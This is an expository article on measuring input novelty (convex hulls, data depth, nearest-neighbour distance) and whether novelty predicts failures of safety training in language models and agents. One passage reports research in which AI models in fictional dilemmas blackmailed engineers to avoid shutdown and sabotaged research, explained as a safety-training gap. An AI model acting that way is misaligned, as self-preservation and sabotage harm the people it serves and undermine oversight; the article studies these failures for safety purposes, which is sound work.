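# Interpolation and extrapolation in large models and agents: how to measure whether an input is new, and whether that predicts failures of safety training

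## What has to be chosen before an input can be called new

Interpolation means estimating a value between known data points, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. Someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock interpolates to estimate it at one, and extrapolates to estimate it at midnight. In machine learning, people say a model interpolates when an input resembles its training data and extrapolates when it does not, and they expect it to perform worse when it extrapolates. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, describe that expectation as common in the field and dispute it.

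The expectation matters for large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to answer or continue a user's text (the prompt). Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests using a limited set of examples, then release them to people who send requests that nobody anticipated. Many of the models also work as agents that run commands, read files and send messages, so some of their inputs result from their own earlier actions. If a measure of how new an input is (a novelty score) rose before safety training failed, developers could use it to decide where to test and when to step in. Several novelty scores exist, but they can rank the same inputs in opposite orders because "new" can be defined in different ways.

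### Three meanings of one word

To judge whether an input is new, we compare this input, the query, with a body of data, the reference set. Once each input is represented as a list of numbers, it is a point in space, and we can ask where the query lies among the reference points. Balestriero and colleagues give the usual formal definition: a query interpolates if it falls inside the convex hull of the data or on its boundary, and extrapolates otherwise. The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the points, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. They trace the terms to Andrey Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener, who in the 1940s used "extrapolation" for predicting the future of a random process and "interpolation" for filling in a moment between two observations. Balestriero and colleagues also argue that in high dimensions practically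 every new input falls outside the hull, which is a problem for using the hull as a test of novelty.

Researchers never agreed on what "interpolation" and "extrapolation" mean. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adopts the hull definition and reports in a footnote finding no existing definition in the machine-learning literature. Some writers had used the terms for position relative to the hull, others for strong generalisation of any kind, where generalisation means doing well on inputs the model did not train on. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) gives both the hull definition and an "intuitive and imprecise" one, under which a model extrapolates when it correctly predicts data points considerably different from the training data.

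Statisticians often say that a model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, noise included, so that its training error is zero. This definition doesn't depend on the query. In classical theory, a perfect fit was a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned accidents of its training data and will do badly on fresh data. Large neural networks often fit perfectly and do well anyway, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls benign interpolation. As a model's capacity grows, its error on fresh data first falls and then rises, up to the "interpolation threshold" where the model is just large enough to fit everything. Past that threshold the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) gives a much older example,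 the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which stores the whole training set and gives each query the answer of the closest stored example. With unlimited data, and under some smoothness assumptions, its expected error is at most twice that of the best possible rule.

A query can land outside the hull of the training data whether or not the model fits that data, as *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) points out. Large language models usually don't fit their main training text exactly. According to *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2024), the standard recipe makes a single pass over the data, which left Llama 2 7B, a mid-sized model from Meta, with a loss of about 1.75 after roughly one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A perfect fit would have a loss of 0.

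"Interpolation" is also used to criticise AI, meaning that a model only recombines what it has seen. François Chollet, an AI researcher, tells readers of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* never to expect "anything more than crude interpolation between its training samples" from a model. In a remark quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), he attributed the workings of language models to "memorization and interpolation". A later chapter of the textbook describes the model as a database of memorised small programs and a prompt as an address in it. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) makes a milder criticism, granting that AI is very strong at "searching and recombining existing ideas" but doubting that it can build deep new theory. The essay counts even an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 as recombination. That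 conjecture was a famous 80-year-old problem in geometry, so recombination can evidently solve hard problems. These criticisms concern what a model can produce, which is a separate question from whether its input is new, since a model could write something original in reply to an ordinary question or recite a memorised paragraph in reply to a bizarre one.

From here on, interpolation and extrapolation refer to the place of a query relative to data. The recombination charge comes back once.

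### When the inputs change

A distribution is, loosely, how often each kind of input turns up. Supervised learning assumes that training examples and later test examples come from the same distribution, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as a contract. In deployment, inputs often come from a different distribution than the training inputs did. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and they call an input from the changed part "out-of-distribution".

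*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a system that operates in more rain or fog than its designers planned for. This changes the mix of scenes but not the right answer for any given scene. In other cases, some answers become more or less common while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. For example, a disease that used to be rare may become common among a clinic's patients while its symptoms stay the same.

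Novelty is harder to detect when the inputs stay the same but the right response changes. For example, an intruder may ask for a password reset in exactly the words the account holder would use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that familiar-looking inputs do not guarantee familiar conditions. A novelty score computed from the inputs alone cannot detect this kind of change, however well designed it is.

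A model's error can rise, stay the same or even fall when its inputs shift. Write R_P for its average error on the training distribution and R_Q for its average error in deployment. Then R_Q = R_P + (R_Q − R_P). Ordinary learning theory addresses how well a finite sample reveals R_P, but not the difference in brackets. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, low error in training implies low error on a new distribution only given some known relation between the two distributions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly denies that the risk of catastrophe rises steadily with an unspecified distance between distributions. Which features changed matters more. So whether a given novelty score predicts failure has to be tested by experiment.

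### What safety training consists of

Safety training is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and act within intended limits. It normally follows pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict general text. *SG-Bench* (2024) describes the usual procedure. Annotators record which of several responses to a prompt they prefer, based partly on harmlessness, and training then makes the model more likely to give responses like those. Some developers also write hostile prompts with safe answers for the model to imitate.

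*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses Direct Preference Optimization, a common training method. Each example consists of a prompt, a safe response and an unsafe response. Training raises the probability of the safe response relative to the unsafe one, measured against a reference copy of the model. The examples come from two public datasets, with 43,452 and 49,388 pairs.

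The preference labels in those datasets often didn't match safety. Kumar and colleagues had another AI model label every response as safe or unsafe. It labeled 82.2% of the "chosen" responses in one dataset unsafe, since annotators had only picked the less bad of two. In the other dataset, it labeled 87.2% of the "rejected" responses safe, because responses there were rejected for being unhelpful. A query can therefore be close to a safety-training example and still get a bad response, if the example taught the model the wrong lesson.

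A safety failure is behaviour that safety training was meant to prevent, on an input where the model is able to behave as intended. *SG-Bench* credits Wei and colleagues (2023) with one of the main explanations, which is that safety training generalises less widely than pretraining, so the model can handle some inputs competently that its safety training does not extend to. If that is right, the same prompt can be familiar relative to pretraining and new relative to safety training.

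### Familiar to which data?

Anyone who calls an input new has made four choices, usually without announcing them: a reference set, a space, a unit and a score.

The first choice is the reference set, meaning the data an input is compared with. A modern model is trained on several datasets, and a query could be common in the pretraining text but absent from all the others. Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusual in that its developers published the data for every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) list up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text, 100 billion tokens of selected material for a middle stage, and 50 or 100 billion more for learning to handle long documents. The model is then trained on separate sets of demonstrations, preference pairs and practice problems.

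When the reference set is web-scale pretraining text, it is hard to find an input that is clearly new. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary as blurry for this reason. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided the problem by using a model trained from scratch on short stories generated by GPT-4. Those stories contained essentially no typos, so stories with typos were clearly new to the model, though typos would be very familiar to a model trained on the internet.

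The same reversal occurs in a case with more at stake. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested AI models from across the industry as agents in fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behaviour in the Claude 4 models largely to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the harmlessness training consisted of chat with a user, with no tools for the model to call. An agent with tools and a reason to misuse them is new relative to that data. When the researchers added tool definitions to the chat exercises, misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

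The dilemma is familiar from pretraining text, since science fiction has many stories about machines that turn on their makers. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that where safety training gives too little coverage, the model falls back on what pretraining made likely and treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. Two experiments fit this hypothesis. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its training about Claude did not apply to the character. Extra training on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also significantly reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories were not written around the test scenarios.

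The evidence comes from changing the training and observing the resulting behaviour, without measuring how far the prompts lay from the pretraining text or the safety-training data. The explanation may be incomplete, but the safety-training data, the narrower reference set, is more useful for warning here. A monitor that compared these prompts with it would have had reason to flag them, whereas one that used pretraining text could well have treated them as ordinary.

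### Space, unit and score

Measuring the distance between inputs requires representing them as numbers, and different representations put different inputs close together. Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* uses the example of handwritten digits, where each image is 28 by 28 pixels and so is a point with 784 coordinates. Averaging the pixels of two digits gives the point exactly halfway between them, but the resulting image is usually not a digit. A trained network can often produce a different path between the two digits, along which every image still looks like handwriting. A claim that an input lies "between" two examples therefore means little unless it specifies the space.

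Whether a whole test set counts as new can depend on the space in which it is compared with the training data. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examined models that predict properties of materials, using test sets built from chemical or structural groups missing from the training data. By intuition these sets were all out-of-distribution, yet the models did surprisingly well on many of them. In the space of the models' representations, the vectors of internal activations that a model computes from an input, many of the "new" materials lay within the region covered by the training data. Only a handful of the test sets had large amounts of data outside it. Much of what had looked like successful extrapolation was therefore interpolation in that representation space.

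The unit that is called new can be a token, a prompt, a task, or a trajectory (the whole sequence of observations and actions in one run of an agent). An agent that reads a file, compresses it and uploads the archive has taken three ordinary steps. But if the file holds customer records and the server belongs to a stranger, the whole trajectory may be unlike any in the agent's training.

Whether a language model's text is more or less novel than human text can depend on the length of the word sequences compared. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) measured the share of word sequences in generated text that were absent from the training data. For models trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles, 2% to 3% of two-word sequences were new, against 6% in human-written text from the same source. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17% to 22% against 31%.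 Beyond six words, almost every generated sequence was new, and the generated text was more novel than the human text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) repeated the comparison with another family of models, Pythia, and found the opposite pattern. The generated text was more novel than human text in short sequences and less novel in sequences longer than four words. The two studies used different models and training data, so their results do not strictly contradict each other.

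The last choice is the score, the rule that turns a query and a reference set into a number. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines out-of-distribution detection as identifying inputs that differ from the training distribution, but many detection methods test something slightly different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that methods based on internal features test whether an input's features lie far from those of the training inputs, not whether the input came from another distribution. Such methods will score an input from another distribution as normal if the model's features do not reflect the difference. Two scores can therefore disagree about an input even when both are computed correctly.

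### Eight points on a circle

The disagreement is easier to follow in a small example. The reference set is eight points spaced every 45 degrees around a circle of radius 1, starting with (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). The space is the flat plane with ordinary straight-line distance, and the unit is a single point. The two queries are a centre query at (0, 0) and an edge query at (1.1, 0).

The simplest score is nearest-neighbour distance. Compute the distance from the query q to every point x in the reference set, and keep the smallest:

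d(q) = min ‖q − x‖, over all x in the reference set.

The centre query lies at distance 1 from all eight points, so its score is 1. The edge query's nearest point, at (1, 0), is 0.1 away, so its score is 0.1. Neighbouring points on the circle are about 0.77 apart, so the centre query is farther from its nearest data point than neighbouring data points are from each other, and the edge query is much closer.

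By this score the centre query is ten times as new. But the score depends on only one of the eight reference points. Adding a ninth at (0, 0) would lower the centre query's score from 1 to 0 and leave the edge query's unchanged. The score also doesn't reflect that the centre query has data on every side, or that the edge query lies farther out than any reference point. Those facts might affect how well a model does. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* says that a model may do better just outside the region its data cover, with a training point close by, than inside it where the data are sparse, but adds that the outside is harder in most practical cases.

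Suppose the eight points were safety-training examples, and a developer had time to check the model's response to only one of the two queries. Which one is newer?

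## The convex hull test, and why almost every high-dimensional input fails it

A query passes the convex hull test if it equals some weighted average of the reference points. The centre query passes because it is the average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The edge query fails because no weighted average of points on a circle of radius 1 can lie 1.1 from the centre. The test therefore ranks the edge query as newer than the centre query, the opposite of the ranking by nearest-neighbour distance.

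### Running the test

To test a query q against reference points x₁, …, x_N, look for weights w₁, …, w_N that meet three conditions:

- w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N = q
- w₁ + … + w_N = 1
- w_i ≥ 0 for every i.

The query lies in the hull exactly when such weights exist. Finding them is a linear program, a problem in which every condition is a linear equation or inequality. Standard software either returns a set of weights or establishes that none exists. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* notes that checking a single point is feasible, even though computing the whole surface of the hull can be intractable.

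The third condition is easy to forget, and the program printed in that paper omits it. Without it, weights can be negative. Weights of 1.05 on (1, 0) and −0.05 on (−1, 0) sum to 1 and give (1.1, 0), so the edge query would pass, as would every other point in the plane.

A yes or no doesn't tell us how far outside a query lies. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, therefore computed the distance to the hull:

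h(q) = min ‖q − (w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N)‖, over all weights that sum to 1 with none negative.

The distance is 0 for any query inside the hull. For the edge query, the smallest distance is 0.1, reached by putting all the weight on (1, 0). The calculation also gives the nearest point of the hull and the reference points that combine to form it.

A third query shows why it helps to measure the distance to the hull as well as whether a query is inside it. This query lies on the same circle as the eight reference points, halfway along the arc between (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), but their hull is an octagon, and the query is 0.076 outside its nearest side. With 80 evenly spaced reference points, a query halfway between two neighbours would be only 0.0008 outside. It would still fail the test, even if any finite number of other points on the circle were added.

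### Enclosing the centre

How many random reference points does it take to enclose a query? For the centre of the data, the mathematician James Wendel found an exact answer in the early 1960s. Draw N points independently from a d-dimensional distribution that is symmetric about its centre, so that each point is as likely as its mirror image. Leaving aside degenerate cases, such as three points on one line through the centre, the probability that the centre falls outside their hull is

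P = [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)] / 2^(N−1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

The proof is mostly counting. The centre falls outside the hull exactly when all the points lie on one side of some flat boundary through the centre. Because of the symmetry, we can toss a coin for each point and replace it with its mirror image through the centre on tails without changing the distribution. N points give 2^N equally likely outcomes. The number of outcomes that put every point on one side of some boundary equals the number of regions that N flat boundaries through the centre cut the space into. In the plane, eight lines through the centre make 16 regions, so the hull of eight random points around a circle misses the centre with probability 16/256, or 1 in 16.

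*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) restates the formula as the probability of at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When N = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, and getting at most d − 1 heads is as likely as getting at least d. So 2d points enclose the centre with probability 1/2.

In 100 dimensions, only 200 points are needed for an even chance that their convex hull contains the centre. The probability changes abruptly around that number. With 150 points, the centre is outside the hull more than 99.9% of the time, and with 300 the probability that it is outside is below one in 100 million.

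### Enclosing a typical point

The centre is the easiest point to enclose, but in high dimensions few queries lie near it. Half the volume of a 100-dimensional ball is in the outermost 0.7% of its radius, so a query drawn at random from the ball is almost always close to the surface. The convex hull can enclose that query only if some reference points lie in the small cap between it and the surface.

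Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, proved a rule that covers central and outlying queries alike. Cut the space in two with a flat boundary, and note what share of the distribution falls on the query's side. Let α be the smallest share that any such cut can give. (This is the query's depth, which for a finite reference set falls to zero outside the hull.) If N* is the number of random points that enclose the query with probability at least 1/2, then for any distribution

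1/(2α) ≤ N* ≤ (3d + 1)/α.

The lower limit is intuitive. If only one point in a million falls on the query's side of some cut, a reference set of a few thousand will probably have no points on that side, which would put the query outside the hull.

At the centre of symmetric data, α is at least 1/2, so a number of samples proportional to d is enough for the convex hull to contain the centre. In a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve extended to d dimensions, with the same spread in each), a typical point lies about √d standard deviations from the centre. In 20 dimensions, α at such a point is about 4 in a million, so by the rule, N* is between 130,000 and 16 million. In 100 dimensions, N* is at least 6 × 10²².

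The number of points needed grows at a different rate for data of other shapes. If the reference points are random corners of a cube, their hull takes up most of the cube once N passes roughly 1.21^d, according to earlier work described in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019). This threshold still grows exponentially, but in 100 dimensions it is a few hundred million points, far fewer than the Gaussian needs, because the corners are the cube's most outlying points.

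### What Bárány and Füredi proved

Balestriero and colleagues begin with a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball. As they state it, when the dimension d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. This threshold is about 51 at d = 20 and about 10¹³ at d = 100. The figure of 51 seems suspiciously low, because by Wendel's theorem 40 points in 20 dimensions have only an even chance of enclosing the centre.

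They credit the theorem to Bárány and Füredi (1988), who studied a different event. In that event, all N points are corners of their own hull, so none of them lies inside the hull of the rest. For any fixed ε > 0, Bárány and Füredi proved that the probability of this tends to 1 when N = 2^(d/2) d^(−ε), and to 0 when N = 2^(d/2) d^(3/4 + ε).

This implies one half of the stated theorem. If the new point and the N earlier ones are all corners of their joint hull, then the new point lies outside the hull of the earlier ones. So when N is below 2^(d/2)/d, a new point almost certainly extrapolates.

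Above the upper threshold, at least one of the N points probably lies inside the hull of the rest. That tells us almost nothing about the chance that a particular new point lies inside the hull, because the statement holds even if only one of 10¹⁵ points is enclosed.

The second half is also false, as a short argument shows. Give the large ball a radius of 1. For each reference point x, draw a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the large ball to x. Together these smaller balls cover the hull. To see why, take any q in the hull, so that q is an average of the reference points. Then q·q is the same average of the numbers q·x, so at least one reference point has q·x ≥ q·q, which is exactly the condition for q to lie in that point's small ball. Each small ball has at most half the radius of the large one, hence at most 1/2^d of its volume. Therefore

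probability that a new point is in the hull ≤ N / 2^d.

With 51 points in 20 dimensions, this probability is at most 0.005%. With 10¹³ points in 100 dimensions, it is about 10⁻¹⁷. The probability approaches 0 in a range where, according to the stated theorem, it should approach 1.

Bonnet and colleagues found how many points it takes for a new point to go from probably outside the hull to probably inside. If the number of points N grows like (d/2x)^(d/2) for some fixed x, the probability that a new point is inside tends to e^(−x). For an even chance, x is about 0.69, and the formula gives about 4 × 10¹¹ points at d = 20 and 10⁹³ at d = 100. The formula becomes exact only in the limit of large d, so these figures show only the rough scale. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (2018) also found that the number of points must grow superexponentially, meaning that it eventually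 outgrows any fixed number raised to the power d.

The mistake doesn't undermine Balestriero and colleagues' argument, which depends only on the half of the claim that is true. Interpolation would take far more data than their threshold.

### Flat dimensions and curved ones

Real data rarely fill the space that contains them. One objection is that photographs, for example, lie on a surface with few intrinsic dimensions, meaning that few coordinates are needed to locate a point on it. If so, a convex hull might need far fewer reference points to contain a new photograph than the pixel count suggests.

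Balestriero and colleagues tested this with three simulations, which the researcher Laura Ruis reran on a smaller scale for a blog post. In the first, the data were Gaussian in d dimensions, and a new point had an even chance of being inside the convex hull with about 10 reference points in two dimensions and about 250 in seven. In the second, the data lay on a curve that wound through all d dimensions. The curve's intrinsic dimension was always 1, but the number of points needed still grew exponentially with d. In the third, the data were Gaussian within a flat four-dimensional subspace of a larger space, and enlarging the outer space did not change the number of points needed.

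The dimension that matters for the hull test is therefore that of the smallest flat subspace containing all the data. The third query on the circle shows why. One coordinate, the angle, locates a point on a circle, but the circle's hull is two-dimensional, and a new point on the circle always falls outside the hull of the old ones. Similarly, a curved surface with few intrinsic dimensions can require a flat subspace with hundreds of dimensions to contain it.

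Balestriero and colleagues tested three standard collections of real images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (over a million larger photographs). They cropped each image to a small central patch, or shrank it, and measured the share of test images that lay inside the convex hull of the training images. That share fell exponentially as they kept more pixels, and was negligible long before they reached the full image.

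They then repeated the count in the representations of ResNet18, an image-recognition network that turns each image into 512 numbers. With 10 of those numbers chosen at random, 90% to 95% of test images were inside the hull, depending on the collection. With 20 numbers the range was 21% to 52%, and with 30 it was 0% to 14%. Adding more numbers cannot raise the share, because a weighted average that reproduces all 512 numbers of an image also reproduces any 30 of them. An image that is outside the hull on 30 numbers is therefore outside on all 512.

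Training the network generally didn't bring more test images inside the hull. In 30 dimensions, 1% of ImageNet test images were inside with a trained network, 3% with an untrained one, and 22% when a random linear map replaced the network. Only MNIST had more images inside with the trained network, and most of its images were still outside.

Yousefzadeh had already found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the training hull in pixel space. For CIFAR-10, the same held in the 64 numbers that a trained network computes just before classifying an image. The CIFAR-10 training hull has a diameter of 13,621, which is the largest distance between any two training images. The farthest test image lies about 3,500 outside the hull, which Yousefzadeh gives as 27% of the diameter. Two training images are 4,838 apart on average, and the closest pair are 701 apart.

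Those distances are moderate. After Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixels of every image, the test images lay orders of magnitude farther from the hull. Real test images therefore fail the test but are much closer to the training data than arbitrary points would be. Yousefzadeh therefore makes a distinction that the hull test does not, between moderate extrapolation, such as recognising a new photograph of a shoe after training on shoes, and leaving the subject altogether, such as using the shoe classifier to find tumours in liver scans.

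### What hull membership can predict

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that deployed models are almost always extrapolating, and that hull membership is a poor guide to how well a model will perform. At least in high dimensions, the second claim follows from the first. The classifiers label most test images correctly and some incorrectly. If all the images are outside the hull, we can't use hull membership to predict which ones a classifier will get wrong.

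The test can be informative when data has fewer dimensions. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* covered 109 tabular datasets, most with far fewer columns than an image has pixels. It compared the F1 score, a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1, for test points inside and outside the training hull. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, averaged 0.88 inside and 0.82 outside. The two other methods scored 0.85 inside and 0.76 outside, and 0.82 inside and 0.78 outside. All three scores were modestly lower outside the hull. But points outside a hull also tend to be farther from the nearest training example, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that distance from the effect of being outside the hull.

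Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, did separate them in a reply to Balestriero and colleagues. Bonnasse-Gahot accepts their geometry but disputes their choice of space. In the example given, two neurons each respond most strongly to a different position along a line. On the line, every position between two training examples is inside their hull. When the two neurons' responses are plotted against each other, the line becomes a curve, and all the positions between the examples fall off the straight segment that joins them. Those positions now count as extrapolation, although the inputs are the same.

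To recover the underlying space, Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and freeze it.
2. Train an autoencoder to rebuild the 128 numbers in the classifier's last hidden layer, with a middle layer of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers.
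3. Feed the rebuilt numbers back into the classifier and check whether its accuracy holds up.
4. Compare test and training images in the middle layer, using the hull test.

Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In spaces that small, almost all the test images lay inside the training hull. More accurate classifiers also needed fewer numbers. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that these networks do interpolate by the hull definition.

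The two papers' counts are compatible, and random data would produce much the same pattern. The table compares the shares that the two papers report with the result of applying Hayakawa and colleagues' rule to a typical point of Gaussian data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

| Dimensions | Points needed for an even chance of enclosing a typical Gaussian query | Share of test images inside the hull |
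|---|---|---|
| 8 | 210 to 11,000 | almost all (Bonnasse-Gahot) |
| 10 | 640 to 40,000 | 92% of CIFAR-10 (Balestriero and colleagues) |
| 16 | 16,000 to 1.5 million | about half (Bonnasse-Gahot) |
| 20 | 130,000 to 16 million | 21% of CIFAR-10 (Balestriero and colleagues) |
| 30 | 23 million to 4 billion | 0% of CIFAR-10 (Balestriero and colleagues) |

Most images are inside the hull when 50,000 is above the range and outside when it is below. The outcome seems to depend mostly on the number of dimensions and the number of reference points, neither of which is a property of the input being tested. Bonnasse-Gahot reasonably prefers eight dimensions, because the classifier needs no more. But in eight dimensions, 50,000 examples would enclose most new points even if the data were structureless noise, so the result is weak evidence that the networks succeed because they interpolate.

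The 16-number space was more useful because about half the test images fell on each side of the boundary, so Bonnasse-Gahot could check whether the boundary mattered. A statistical model predicted whether the network would classify each image correctly, using hull membership, distance to the nearest training image, and the interaction of the two. Distance mattered more than membership. Images far from any training example were more likely to be misclassified even if they were inside the hull, and images close to an example were likely to be classified correctly even if they were just outside it. The effect of membership varied across combinations of network and dataset. The effect of distance was more consistent, although some distance measures showed no effect in the weakest case, a simple network trained on CIFAR-10.

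An input's distance to the hull may also be informative, even when knowing whether it lies inside the hull isn't. Yousefzadeh cites earlier work with Huang that reduced MNIST images to 100 numbers and measured each test image's distance to ten hulls, one for each digit. Those distances were enough to predict the correct digit for more than 98.5% of the test images.

All of this evidence comes from small classifiers, mostly of images, with one correct label per input, and none of these experiments measured anything like a language model's refusal of a harmful request. The geometry still applies to language models. Their internal vectors typically have between 512 and 8,192 coordinates, according to *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026). If the vectors were Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, enclosing a typical one would take more than 10¹¹² examples even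 at the bottom of that range. Real vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the number, but safety-training sets have only tens of thousands of examples. If a set has fewer examples than coordinates, its hull is flat and has no volume for a new point to fall into.

A monitor that flagged every prompt outside the hull of the safety-training data would therefore flag practically all prompts, including harmless ones such as requests for recipes. If it first compressed each vector to eight numbers, it might flag almost none. Distance to the nearest training example gives a graded score instead of a yes-or-no result, but the score still depends on the layer and units of measurement.

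### The claim that models only interpolate

Some critics of language models treat the hull as a limit on what the models can do. Kimuya and colleagues formalize this view by defining a "Novelty Horizon". A task lies beyond a model's horizon if it requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations do not encode, or information from after the training data end. They hold that a model cannot reliably perform such a task, and they expect its performance to collapse at the horizon instead of declining gradually.

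Kimuya and colleagues compared real measurements of an electrical short circuit, in which diodes limit the voltage, with data generated by scripts that a GPT-5.2-class model wrote. The model wrote scripts once from basic parameters alone and once with the full laboratory procedure. In the laboratory, voltage and current readings each carry their own sensor noise, so they never satisfy the circuit equation perfectly, and the typical discrepancy was about 0.006 ohms. In the data generated without the procedure, it was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, effectively zero, because the script had calculated one quantity from the other. With the procedure, the model produced only voltages below 0.3 volts and so missed the range in which the diodes matter.

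These failures are clear, but they are poor evidence about the hull. The paper says the task meets all three conditions, so the experiment cannot show which one caused the failures. The paper places the circuit outside the hull only by a verbal argument that no average of examples about resistors, ideal diodes and white noise could reproduce the real measurements. A script that omits independent sensor noise would also produce near-perfect agreement with the circuit equation whether the task lay inside or outside the hull.

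A deeper problem is that the definition requires only "an appropriate vector space". In a space with hundreds of coordinates, nearly every new output is outside the hull, including correct answers to routine questions, so the first condition would put most of models' good outputs beyond the horizon. In a space with eight coordinates, nearly every output is inside, and the condition rules out very little. Bonnasse-Gahot's image classifiers also did not show the predicted collapse at the boundary. Their errors increased with distance on both sides of it.

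Mathematics is a fair test of the claim, because Kimuya and colleagues include mathematical theorems among the laws that a task may have to satisfy. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which was still an open problem, so no training document contained the result. On a plain reading of the third condition, that task was beyond the horizon. Kimuya and colleagues could answer that they deny only reliable performance, which one success doesn't establish. But they also make the stronger claim that language models "cannot extrapolate past" the horizon, which is wrong if the disproof lay beyond it. If the disproof lay within the horizon, a model can settle a famous open problem without extrapolating past it.

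The Schneier on Security essay counted this disproof as recombination. Under the hull definition, "it only recombines" and "it only interpolates" are conflicting criticisms, though people often treat them as the same. For example, prompts can be described by three yes-or-no features: whether the prompt asks for something dangerous, whether it is framed as fiction, and whether it is in a language other than English. The eight possible combinations are the corners of a unit cube. If safety training covered every combination except a dangerous request, framed as fiction, in another language, each feature of the missing prompt would be familiar, and so would each pair. Yet its corner would lie 0.58 outside the hull of the other seven, because averaging them never gives a full "yes" on all three features. Combining familiar pieces in a new way is extrapolation in this sense, so a model that only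 recombined would leave the hull of its training data all the time.

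## Depth: scoring how central an input is

The convex hull test only sorts queries into inside and outside. Depth is a graded score of how central a point is in a cloud of data. It is highest in the middle and falls towards the edges, so a query with low depth counts as new. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in 1975 to extend the median to data with more than one coordinate. On a line, the median has half the data on each side, and Tukey's depth measures how close a point comes to that balance.

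### Halfspace depth

Halfspace depth, also called Tukey depth, is the α in Hayakawa and colleagues' rule: the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat cut through the query. With n reference points,

D(q) = min (1/n) × (number of points with u·x ≤ u·q), over all directions u.

Each direction u defines a cut through q perpendicular to u, and the formula counts the points on one side of the cut or on the cut itself.

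In the circle example, every line through the centre has at least four of the eight points on each side, so the centre query has depth 4/8 = 0.5. A query can score higher only if a data point sits on it. The reference point (1, 0) has depth 1/8, because the vertical line through it has no other data to its right. The edge query has depth 0, because the vertical line through (1.1, 0) has all the data to its left.

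Halfspace depth gives every query outside the convex hull a score of 0, because a flat cut through the query can leave all the data on one side. Queries at (1.1, 0) and (1,000, 0), both outside the hull, therefore get the same score. In high dimensions, practically every query is outside the hull, so practically every query scores 0.

It is also very slow to compute exactly. *Anomaly detection using data depth* (Mozharovskyi and Valla, 2024) reports that the most efficient implemented algorithm takes time proportional to n^(d−1) log n for n points in d dimensions. For 1,000 points in ten dimensions, that is more than 10²⁷ steps.

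### Mahalanobis depth

To rank queries outside the hull, a depth has to keep falling as they move away. The simplest one that does so is based on Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean of the data in units of the data's spread in each direction:

M(q) = √[(q − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (q − μ)].

Here μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, M² is the sum of q's squared standard scores, where a standard score is the number of standard deviations q lies from the mean on one coordinate.

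Correlations matter because a query can have an ordinary value on every coordinate and still be an unusual combination of values. Mozharovskyi and Valla simulated a production line with two measurements per item. Separate limits on each measurement caught three of four faulty items. A rule based on Mahalanobis distance also caught the fourth, whose two measurements were each normal but rarely occurred together.

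Mahalanobis depth turns the distance into a score between 0 and 1:

D(q) = 1 / (1 + M(q)²).

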